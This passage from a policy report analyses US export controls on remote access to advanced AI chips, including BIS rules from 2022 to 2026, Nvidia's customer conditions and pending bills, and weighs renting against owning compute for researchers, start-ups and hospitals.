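The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over commodities, software and technology that are exported from the United States, reexported from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country. A cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation. In a 2009 advisory opinion quoted by WilmerHale, BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) adds that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. BIS took the same view of programs that foreigners use on an American server but can't download.

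According to Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, BIS decided in 2004 that a foreigner doesn't receive controlled technology just by operating a machine. The person would also need information on installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing it. Nobody who rents an H100 by the hour gets that information, so operating the chip wouldn't count as receiving controlled technology.

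These distinctions became important in October 2022, when BIS first limited exports of advanced chips to China. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added a license requirement for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever they took delivery. ByteDance therefore needed a license to put H100s in its own building in Malaysia. The requirement applied to chips exported "for an entity" of this kind, but BIS didn't specify in the rule whether that included chips ByteDance rented from another owner.

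In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to check their customers and report AI training. The proposal relied on emergency powers against malicious cyber activity, so the department didn't have to treat renting out computing power as an export. It had not finalized the proposal when President Biden left office a year later.

BIS also made sales easier for data centers it trusted. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the validated end user program to data centers. Under this program, sellers don't need a separate license for each shipment to a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), approved companies could get advanced chips faster in countries where sales would otherwise require a license, though not in China or other countries under an arms embargo. The rule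 came closer than any earlier US rule to trading easier access for trackable hardware, because approved companies had to keep the inventory logs and file the twice-yearly reports mentioned earlier.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, that could get chips without individual licenses. China, Russia and other countries under an arms embargo could expect a refusal. Dozens of countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fell between these groups.

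For each country in the middle group, the rule capped the total computing power that ordinary buyers could import. BIS would normally approve licenses until the country reached its cap. Some buyers could avoid the cap, as these limits for India show.

| Buyer in India | Limit | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any single buyer, under the small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
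| All buyers with ordinary licenses, together | 790 million TPP through 2027 | 50,000 |
| One national validated end user | More than six times the country's cap | Over 300,000 |
| One universal validated end user | 7% of all the chips it owns | 350,000, if it owns 5 million |

The last two rows are new versions of the 2024 program. A national validated end user could build data centers in specified countries up to a set size. Universal status let companies from the United States and close allies build almost anywhere without further licenses. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. They also had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries, according to CustomsMobile, which keeps an unofficial copy of the regulations.

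The caps favored large operators. Google, with universal status and 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put seven times as much computing power in India as all ordinary Indian buyers combined. An Indian neocloud's order for 10,000 H100s would have been too big for the small-order exception, so the company would have had to compete for part of the country's 50,000. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) advised such companies to apply for national status, which meant reviewing their compliance programs and reconsidering their business with embargoed countries.

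The exception made buying chips fairly easy for small buyers. A buyer had to send BIS a certificate and to report when it reached the yearly limit, according to JD Supra. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice. A laboratory that wanted 100 chips could have bought them with little trouble. So the rule steered large projects toward trusted operators but left room for thousands of small clusters, each up to a hundred times the size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Barnett's proposal would instead make buying hardest for the smallest buyers.

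The rule addressed rentals less directly, by requiring a license to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. A Chinese company could have trained such a model on rented chips in Malaysia, but the provider would have needed a license to send it the weights.

None of this took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. BIS said in the announcement (*News and Updates*, 2026) that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

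### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS promised a new rule in that announcement but didn't issue one until November 2026. In the meantime, it relied partly on warnings. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told sellers that a data center was a red flag if it would train AI models for companies from China or another embargoed country. Such training might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and a foreign company that did it could be added to the Entity List.

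That didn't prohibit ordinary commercial rentals. A data center operator in Singapore still called them "all legally compliant" that November, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025).

BIS announced in a press release that it would stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule, but the rule stayed in the regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule, so it could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, Holland & Knight (2026) reports.

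The confusion extended to the 2023 license requirement for Chinese companies abroad. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, so companies could ask whether BIS had dropped it along with the rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS said it had not dropped the requirement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

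Meanwhile, BIS made it easier to sell some chips to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, says that BIS will consider applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,919, while Nvidia's B200 doesn't because its TPP is 36,000.

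The policy also caps a seller's shipments to China at half of what it supplies to American customers, so if Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could ship up to 200,000 to China. The seller has to show that the exports won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips. The Chinese buyer has to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

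For ten months, a Chinese company that bought H200s had to meet a formal condition on remote users, while a Malaysian company that rented out much faster chips mainly had to consider the 2025 warning. RAND had argued for renting chips to China rather than selling them. US policy in this period allowed both, but set stricter written conditions on sales.

### The November 2026 limit on rentals

BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. An agency can still accept comments on an interim final rule and change it after it takes effect. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

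The main provision requires a license for advanced chips bound for a foreign data center if the exporter knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

TPP is a chip's rated speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. According to National Law Review, it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 of the newer B300s to exceed the limit. The Diffusion Rule's small-order exception was more than twice as large, though it measured a year's purchases rather than the computing power available to renters.

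All the large rentals in the previous section exceed the limit of 12 million TPP. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells have nearly seven times that much, and the cluster that ByteDance planned in Malaysia would have 108 times as much. But the limit still allows 757 H100s, which at 40% utilization could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about four months. A government that wants to stay ahead of China at the frontier may find this acceptable, but Scher and colleagues would not, because they want to prohibit new training runs a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

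Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among their own sites, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. These are sites with physical or digital network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. The rule seems less effective against a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. If the customer connects those clusters itself, the sites might count as linked, but the providers might not know about one another.

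BIS also announced a new reading of its 2023 requirement, under which chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company is the main remote user of a data center, with more than 50% of the data center's computing power. So a small data center can need a license even if it stays below 12 million TPP. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the requirement never applied only to direct recipients. BIS advises companies that violated it to report themselves.

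These hypothetical cases show how the different parts fit together:

| Case | License required? |
|---|---|
| A German neocloud buys 10,000 H100s for European customers | No |
| It rents 500 of them to a Chinese company | No |
| It rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company | Yes, because this exceeds 12 million TPP |
| A neocloud with only 600 H100s rents 400 to a Chinese company | Yes, under BIS's reading of the 2023 rule |
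| A data center in Texas rents 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company | No, because the rule covers only foreign data centers |

### Who has to check whom

The rule makes the chip seller responsible for finding out about the data center's customers. Suppose Dell wants to sell servers to a neocloud in Japan. Dell has to get information about how the neocloud checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. If the neocloud can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that Dell knows of a prohibited use, and Dell has to resolve the doubt before shipping.

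The checks have to go beyond the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers rentals by an unrestricted company that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. In the Japanese case, if the neocloud had a contract with a software company in Tokyo, it would need to know whether that company was working for Tencent. At least on paper, this prevents Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by using an intermediary. But it also requires a neocloud to know something about its customers' own contracts, which customers may not want to reveal.

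The rules still apply after chips are delivered. National Law Review (2026) explains that a data center needs permission if it later starts providing restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Sellers must tell buyers about this requirement. WilmerHale notes that the duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that never imported it, and that data centers run by American companies abroad are not exempt.

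The February 2027 deadline for existing operators comes from a 90-day period in the rule, and the instructions for meeting the deadline are unclear. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify exactly which prohibition a license would lift. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that an executive at a cloud provider told the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, possibly only until it worked out how to comply.

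The rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese company could therefore rent thousands of chips to run a system that chooses which videos people see, as long as the system did nothing else and the exporter reported the arrangement to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

The law here depends on what the chips are doing as well as who rents them, which makes the exception hard to check. Recommender systems also need training, so detecting training wouldn't show whether a customer was improving its video recommendations or building a language model. The provider would probably have to inspect the work more closely or trust the customer.

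BIS used the same rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to have their own chip designs manufactured abroad. It also formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps, the small-order exception and the data center version of the validated end-user program. This ended the inventory logs and twice-yearly reports that came with that program.

### American operators and local buyers

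The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. It decides license applications case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with BIS.

The license requirement doesn't apply if the final recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Instead, the supplier has to send BIS a monthly report, due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, the report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product and its TPP, the quantity, and the transaction date. That should give BIS a useful record of sales, but the list doesn't include serial numbers, so an inspector would need more information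 to check individual chips.

If a university in São Paulo wants to buy eight H100s, the seller will probably need a license, because the rule abolished the small-order exception. The university can instead rent eight H100s from an American cloud company's data center in Brazil, such as Amazon's, without either side needing a license. Amazon can ship more chips to that data center by filing monthly reports, while a Brazilian neocloud with the same customers has to wait for BIS to decide.

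In these five countries, US policy has moved toward what Barnett recommends by making it harder for local organizations to buy chips and giving them a reason to use a hyperscaler. But the exemption depends on nationality rather than size. An American start-up could keep eight chips in a Jakarta office without a license, while Malaysia's largest neocloud would need a license for a single server.

The UAE has a different arrangement. In July 2026 BIS approved its government and certain companies to receive AI chips without individual licenses. Holland & Knight says the November rule requires licenses for other recipients there. The UAE arrangement is closer to the old idea of trusted buyers, and it lets some foreign owners into the favored group.

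In its announcement, BIS says it wants to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the dangers BIS cites: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. BIS doesn't list gathering chips into fewer data centers as an aim. Any consolidation would be a side effect of favoring American operators and of paperwork that large companies can handle more easily.

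The limit on rentals could even spread some work across more data centers. A Chinese developer that used to rent one large cluster now has a reason to use many unconnected providers, renting less than 12 million TPP from each. INF Tech would need seven providers to replace its Blackwells. ByteDance would need at least 109 for the cluster it planned in Malaysia, which is hardly practical. So the rule should work well against the largest renters, but smaller ones might move from a few known buildings to a larger number of less conspicuous ones.

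### Does BIS have the legal authority?

Before the rule came out, Export Law Blog argued that closing the supposed loophole would reverse a longstanding policy and exceed the powers Congress gave BIS. It reasoned that BIS has nothing to license if a customer receives no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. It notes that BIS had supported a bill giving the agency power over remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed such a law.

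BIS has a reasonable argument for restricting chips that haven't yet left the United States. Shipping a chip from the United States to Malaysia is clearly an export, and BIS often restricts exports based on how the recipient will use them. It can argue that serving Chinese customers is one such use.

The argument is weaker for chips already in Malaysia. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. BIS's claim about the 2023 rule is the weakest, given the agency's own published advice. Even if a court rejected both arguments, the license requirement for the five countries would probably survive, because it concerns shipments of hardware.

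Export Law Blog also questions how BIS would discover a forbidden rental in a distant server farm. The rule addresses this mainly by involving the chip sellers. A neocloud that needs more Nvidia chips next year has a reason to answer questions about its customers, and BIS can punish an American seller more easily than a data center abroad. As with Nvidia's own conditions, this leverage is weaker once a neocloud has enough chips.

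### Nvidia's 51% condition

Nvidia reportedly began restricting its cloud customers before BIS did. Its 51% condition dates from the summer of 2026, according to the November *Financial Times* report cited in TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*. Nvidia's sales staff and regional managers communicated the condition verbally, and the company applied it worldwide.

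The evidence for the condition is good but not conclusive. The *Financial Times* cited several people who knew of it, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* reports that Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the condition to the news agency AFP, saying instead that American companies need the world's clouds to run on American chips.

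The 51% figure in Nvidia's condition resembles BIS's test of whether a Chinese company uses more than half of a data center. But Nvidia's condition counts all of a cloud company's Chinese business, while BIS looks at the share of a data center that a restricted company uses. Nvidia's condition is also far looser for a large provider. A company with 10,000 H100s could devote 4,900 to Chinese customers and still meet it, but that would be more than six times BIS's limit.

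### The bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the legal doubt. It would expand BIS's authority to cover foreigners who use controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The House passed it in January 2026, and two Republicans and two Democrats back a Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill has not become law, and if it doesn't before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

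The bill could also affect data centers inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover. A Chinese company that rents chips in Texas gains remote access to them without receiving an export. The bill would let BIS restrict such rentals or permit them under supervision.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. The Chip Security Act, which would require location or inventory checks, is much closer to passing.

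### Rules in other countries

No other government seems to have a comparable rule on who may rent AI chips abroad. Malaysia's planned disclosure requirement is narrower because it doesn't cover customers. It could still complement the American rule, since Malaysian officials could check declared imports against the chips they find in data centers while BIS concentrates on the companies that rent the chips.

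Other governments also have a reason to help enforce the American rule. BIS may extend the license requirement to more countries, and according to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department may take measures, including import restrictions, against countries that tolerate evasion.

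## What do users gain and lose by renting instead of owning?

Most people who use AI chips have nothing to do with export controls or frontier models. But if governments limited chip purchases by small buyers, a chemist, a hospital or a two-person company would have to rent. The harm to them would depend on how many hours of computing they need and whether they can accept someone else controlling the machine.

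### When does buying become cheaper?

An owner pays a lot at the start and little per hour, while a renter pays only by the hour. The two cost the same after this many hours of use:

break-even hours = (purchase price − resale value) ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) puts a server with eight H100 chips at $250,000 to $320,000. The midpoint is $285,000, or about $35,600 per chip. These are estimates from pricing guides, since Nvidia publishes no list price.

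Resale value is the least certain input. Used H100s sell for about $22,000 to $27,000, according to a marketplace estimate in IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), but a chip bought now will be much older when its owner sells it. The larger version of the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, sells for $7,000 to $9,500. If the H100 follows the same pattern, it might sell for $8,000 in three years.

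*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) assumes that data center space costs $150 per kilowatt per month, maintenance costs 3.5% of the purchase price per year, and electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, each chip has fixed running costs of about $3,770 a year, plus 19 cents of electricity for each hour of use. The median on-demand rent in November 2026 was $3.92 an hour, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026).

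An owner pays the fixed costs even while the chip is idle, so whether owning is cheaper than renting depends on utilization, which here means the share of all hours when the chip is running the owner's jobs.

| Utilization | Running cost per hour of use | Break-even hours | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.62 | 8,400 | 1 year |
| 70% | $0.81 | 8,900 | 1.4 years |
| 50% | $1.05 | 9,600 | 2.2 years |
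| 30% | $1.63 | 12,000 | 4.6 years |
| 10% | $4.50 | Never | Never |

An owner who keeps the chip for three years has to use it about 40% of the time for buying to cost less than renting. That threshold would rise to 48% if the chip were worthless by then, and fall to 25% if it still sold for $22,000. The rental price affects the threshold more than the resale value does. *AquiLLM* (2026) found H100s at roughly $2 to $3.50 an hour from specialist providers and $7 to $11 from hyperscalers. The owner would need to use the chip 82% of the time if renting cost $2 an hour, but only 22% if it cost $7. The calculation leaves out interest and networking equipment, which would both make buying less attractive.

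Long reservations change the comparison because the renter also pays for idle hours. At Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 an hour, one H100 costs about $86,000 over three years, compared with $44,000 for an owner who runs it constantly. The gap was wider in 2024, when a server with eight A100s cost under $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

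### University groups

Renting suits a group that needs a lot of computing power once. Khandelwal and colleagues measured how long it would take to repeat the training of Pythia-1B, a small language model. Four H100s in a $130,000 machine would take eight days, and two gaming cards costing $4,000 in total would take 108 days. At the November median price, renting four H100s for eight days costs about $3,000. The group would have to repeat the training 43 times before the rent matched the machine's price.

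Few academics rent, though. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A typical respondent could use four chips for days at a time. The sample was small and recruited partly through Twitter. However, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), a report by scientists, also found that public clouds met researchers' technical needs but tended to be prohibitively expensive.

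Most academics use a campus cluster, which is already a kind of cloud because they submit jobs over the network and may never see the chips. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, studied a university cluster of 319 A100s over ten days in fall 2024. The median wait was nearly two hours for one chip and two days for several. Yet on average the jobs kept only 29% of the chips' processing units busy.

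A cloud company would bill for the whole hour even if a job barely used the chip, so that low figure doesn't mean the university should have rented. But renting would let people choose a cheaper chip. Half the jobs averaged below 5% use of the processing units, and some of those might have run just as well on a gaming card such as the RTX 4090, which rents for 48 cents an hour.

If universities couldn't buy chips, most of their researchers would lose free computing time rather than physical possession of chips. A student can try an idea that might fail on a campus cluster without asking anyone for money, but each failed experiment in the cloud adds to a bill.

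### Start-ups

A start-up that wants 64 H100s for a month would spend about $2.3 million to buy them, but only about $180,000 to rent them at the November median price. Renting also lets it switch to newer chips without selling the old ones.

Finding 64 chips to rent can be difficult. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. Half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of that size had nothing left, and some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it knows the market well but also has a commercial interest in it.

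Providers preferred contracts of a year or more, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives 25% as the typical prepayment. At the March price of $2.35 an hour, a one-year contract for eight H100s cost about $165,000, including $41,000 in advance. A young company without much cash might find that almost as hard to arrange as a loan for a server.

Rental prices can also rise after a start-up has built its product around rented chips. The one-year rental price of an H100 rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. In October, the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. By contrast, people who bought Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 early saw their card gain value. The price of this workstation card, which a small company can install itself, rose from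 about $8,565 in March 2025 to $16,000, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

The market may be easing for small customers. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was looking for chips to rent, said prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips. Supply is harder to judge because Sarı could confirm that chips were available for only 30% of H100 listings, and many of the others gave no stock information.

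### Hospitals, hobbyists and hardware researchers

A hospital that wants a language model to summarize patient records can rent chips under a contract that requires the data to stay in a particular country, and it can use confidential computing to hide the records from the provider. But lawyers still have to approve the transfer. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report, notes that sensitive datasets are very hard to share across institutions. A hospital that owns its server can keep the records in the building.

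Owning may not take much hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimates that Kimi K2, a leading open model at the time, needs 16 A100s costing $240,000, while a small model runs on a $2,000 gaming card. Sixteen A100s equal about five H100s in computing power, so the hospital would be well within the 16-H100 exemption in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. But Barnett's limit on small buyers might stop it from buying the chips.

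Owning saves the hospital money only if it uses the model heavily. Otherwise, it would be paying extra for privacy. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates that at a million tokens a day, a gaming card can take about 24 years to pay for itself compared with a commercial service. At ten million document searches a month, electricity for one card would cost about $290, while the service would cost $1,900 to $15,000.

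A hobbyist gains the most from hourly rental, since four hours on an RTX 4090 cost less than $2. Someone who experiments every evening may prefer to own a card that works offline and doesn't require an account. They could still buy one under a limit on AI chip sales if the limit excluded gaming cards, but Barnett doesn't say whether it would.

Researchers who study the hardware itself lose the most by renting, because the provider decides what they may measure. Sheinberg and colleagues could install their monitoring program because the university's administrators agreed that it would hardly slow the cluster. Renting does give these researchers a wider choice of machines. Through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US public program, they can try unusual processors from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, according to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR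 Pilot for AI Research* (2026).

Cloud companies are unlikely to let a customer open a server, replace its firmware or try to extract a chip's secret key, but someone has to try such attacks to test whether location verification works. Gargiulo and Kulp's power measurements also required physical access to a chip. A strict limit on small purchases could therefore hinder the research needed to improve tracking.

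### How far do public programs reach?

The US National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 to give researchers free access to computing power, data and models. Within two and a half years, it reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). Small start-up requests take up to two weeks, and larger ones require a three-page proposal, according to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

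The pilot's capacity was modest. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early estimate by a research center at Georgetown University, put the pilot's hardware at roughly 5,000 H100s. Projects could use it only for limited periods, so they received about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, roughly what DeepSeek used to train one model, V3.

NSF is now making the program permanent, with $35 million over five years for an operations center. The money pays for management and support but not chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Much of the computing capacity has to come from other agencies and the program's industry partners, of which NSF counts more than 25. These companies could instead rent the same chips to paying customers. An NSF official expected the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's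 *NSF's AI agenda*.

Rich universities can offer their own staff more computing power. Harvard's Kempner Institute offers faculty up to 64 chips for 30 days, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner Institute announces 2026 Accelerator Awards request for proposals*. If those were H100s, renting all 64 for 30 days at the November median price would cost about $180,000.

Free national resources haven't closed this gap. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of users of the national systems from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Smaller colleges often have fewer people who can write proposals or prepare software for a large machine. Cloud access gives everyone a way to reach the chips, but in practice it has been much broader geographically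 than across institutions.

Other countries ration public computing time in similar ways. In Canada, researchers submitted 702 applications to the national competition in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2016, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025). Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* reports that Britain is spending £76 million on four new national systems, two of them based on AI chips. But *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) found that the main bottleneck there was reviewing applications. Some services took months to award time, and one round could take 60 to 100 hours of reviewers' work. The EU's supercomputing program, EuroHPC, is trying to reduce paperwork with a single login and a shared system for allocating time across its machines.

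Better scheduling also raises utilization. The National Research Platform, which links more than 1,400 chips at American institutions, increased its average utilization from 21% to 31% after introducing reservations for its A100s, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025).

Access varies even more between countries. One respondent to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues said chips were hard to find in the Middle East, while another expected Swiss universities to share 10,000 H100s. In theory, a researcher in Oman could rent chips in Switzerland or Texas, but they would need a grant that covers foreign cloud bills, data that is allowed to leave the country, and a provider that accepts them as a customer.

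The November export rule makes the difference between renting and owning matter to buyers in Brazil and Southeast Asia who can't get a license. At Amazon's list price in September, renting eight H100s cost $55.04 an hour, or about $480,000 for a full year, while buying the server would cost $285,000.

### Refusal, privacy and permission

A rule that covers only large training runs shouldn't require identity checks for small users. Eight H100s running for a year do about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold that Heim and Egan supported. But the November rule gives foreign neoclouds a reason to check every customer, so a small customer might have to reveal its owners even if it rented only one chip.

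Some honest customers will fail these checks, perhaps because they have complicated ownership, papers in an unfamiliar language or no payment card that the provider accepts. Providers may refuse others even after they pass, because a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment has little to gain from a doubtful $500 account. A buyer refused by a chip seller keeps any chips it already has, but a renter who loses an account can lose its computing power and any data it hasn't copied elsewhere.

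Cloud providers can cut customers off. This appeals to governments, but it makes renting risky for a hospital that relies on a model every day or a researcher whose work embarrasses the provider.

Owners can also run any model they have without asking permission. Customers who rent chips can usually do the same if the provider's terms allow it. People who use a model through a company's online service have much less freedom. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* notes that this limits what scientists can study, because they can't get the model itself.

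The value of this freedom depends on what the models can do. For today's open models, its benefits to privacy and independent research probably outweigh the harm. That would change if someone built the catastrophically dangerous model Barnett fears. But limiting sales would hurt hospitals and researchers immediately, while the benefit depends on a danger that may never arrive or may come from a large data center.

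### Protecting small users

An exemption for small purchases would help the people who most need to own their chips. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents per owner would cover hospitals, hobbyists, most hardware researchers, and academics, who typically use one to eight chips at a time. It would not cover the cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied, which is equivalent to about 100 H100s.

Scher and Thiergart consider exempting sites with few chips from monitoring, but warn that developers could combine many of these sites for one large training run. Sellers could reduce this risk by recording the buyer and serial numbers even for exempt sales. Officials could use these records to decide where to start looking, though the records wouldn't stop a determined group of buyers.

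Colocation would suit larger owners such as universities. The break-even calculation already includes the cost of commercial data center space, so moving the chips there would preserve the savings from ownership. Colocation would not help a hospital that needs its records to stay in the building.

Subsidized credits make renting affordable without giving anyone possession of chips. A new company, National Compute, plans to donate $100 million in credits to a US government science program, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. At the November median price, that would rent about 2,900 H100s for a year. But credits in dollars buy less when rents rise. At Nebius, $100,000 bought about 26,000 hours before the October price increase and 22,000 afterwards. Credits for a fixed number of chip-hours would protect users from price increases.

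Public credits also come with conditions. NAIRR projects must produce open, publishable results and should finish within a year, according to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*. These conditions suit many academics, but not a start-up with a secret product or a hospital that needs a permanent service.

Governments that push people toward the cloud could require providers to offer some capacity in small amounts, without long contracts or large prepayments. They could also require providers to explain refusals, allow appeals and give customers time to retrieve their data. Providers would pass on some of the cost of keeping chips available, so small users might pay more per hour for this capacity.

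A notice period would make it harder for the government to stop a dangerous project immediately, but the risk from small customers is low. In ten days, eight H100s can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a third of what even Scher and colleagues would leave unrestricted.

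## What does reliance on a few cloud owners mean for countries and markets?

If a country's companies and ministries rent from two or three American cloud firms, a foreign government may be the one that decides to cut them off. The country would then have fewer alternatives than a hospital that loses its cloud account and can look for another provider.

In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft. The European Union had sanctioned Nayara, but India had not. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court. That September, Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Neither case involved large amounts of AI computing power, but an American company enforced European law on an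 Indian customer and its own terms of service on part of a foreign army.

A customer's data can also be subject to foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018, American authorities can order an American provider to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores the data. A French ministry that rents servers near Paris from Amazon therefore can't assume that only French courts can order access to its files.

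### Chips at home under a foreign operator

Compute sovereignty is a country's ability to use and govern AI computing power without another country's permission. Governments often pursue it by attracting data centers, but hosting them provides only part of it.

| Arrangement | Can the national government inspect the chips? | Who abroad can interrupt the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips in another country | No | The provider, its home government and the host government |
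| A foreign company's data center at home | Yes, if national law allows | The provider and its home government |
| A national company's data center with imported chips | Yes, if national law allows | Nobody directly, but suppliers can refuse new chips, parts and updates |
| A data center the state owns and runs | Yes | Nobody directly, but suppliers can refuse new chips, parts and updates |

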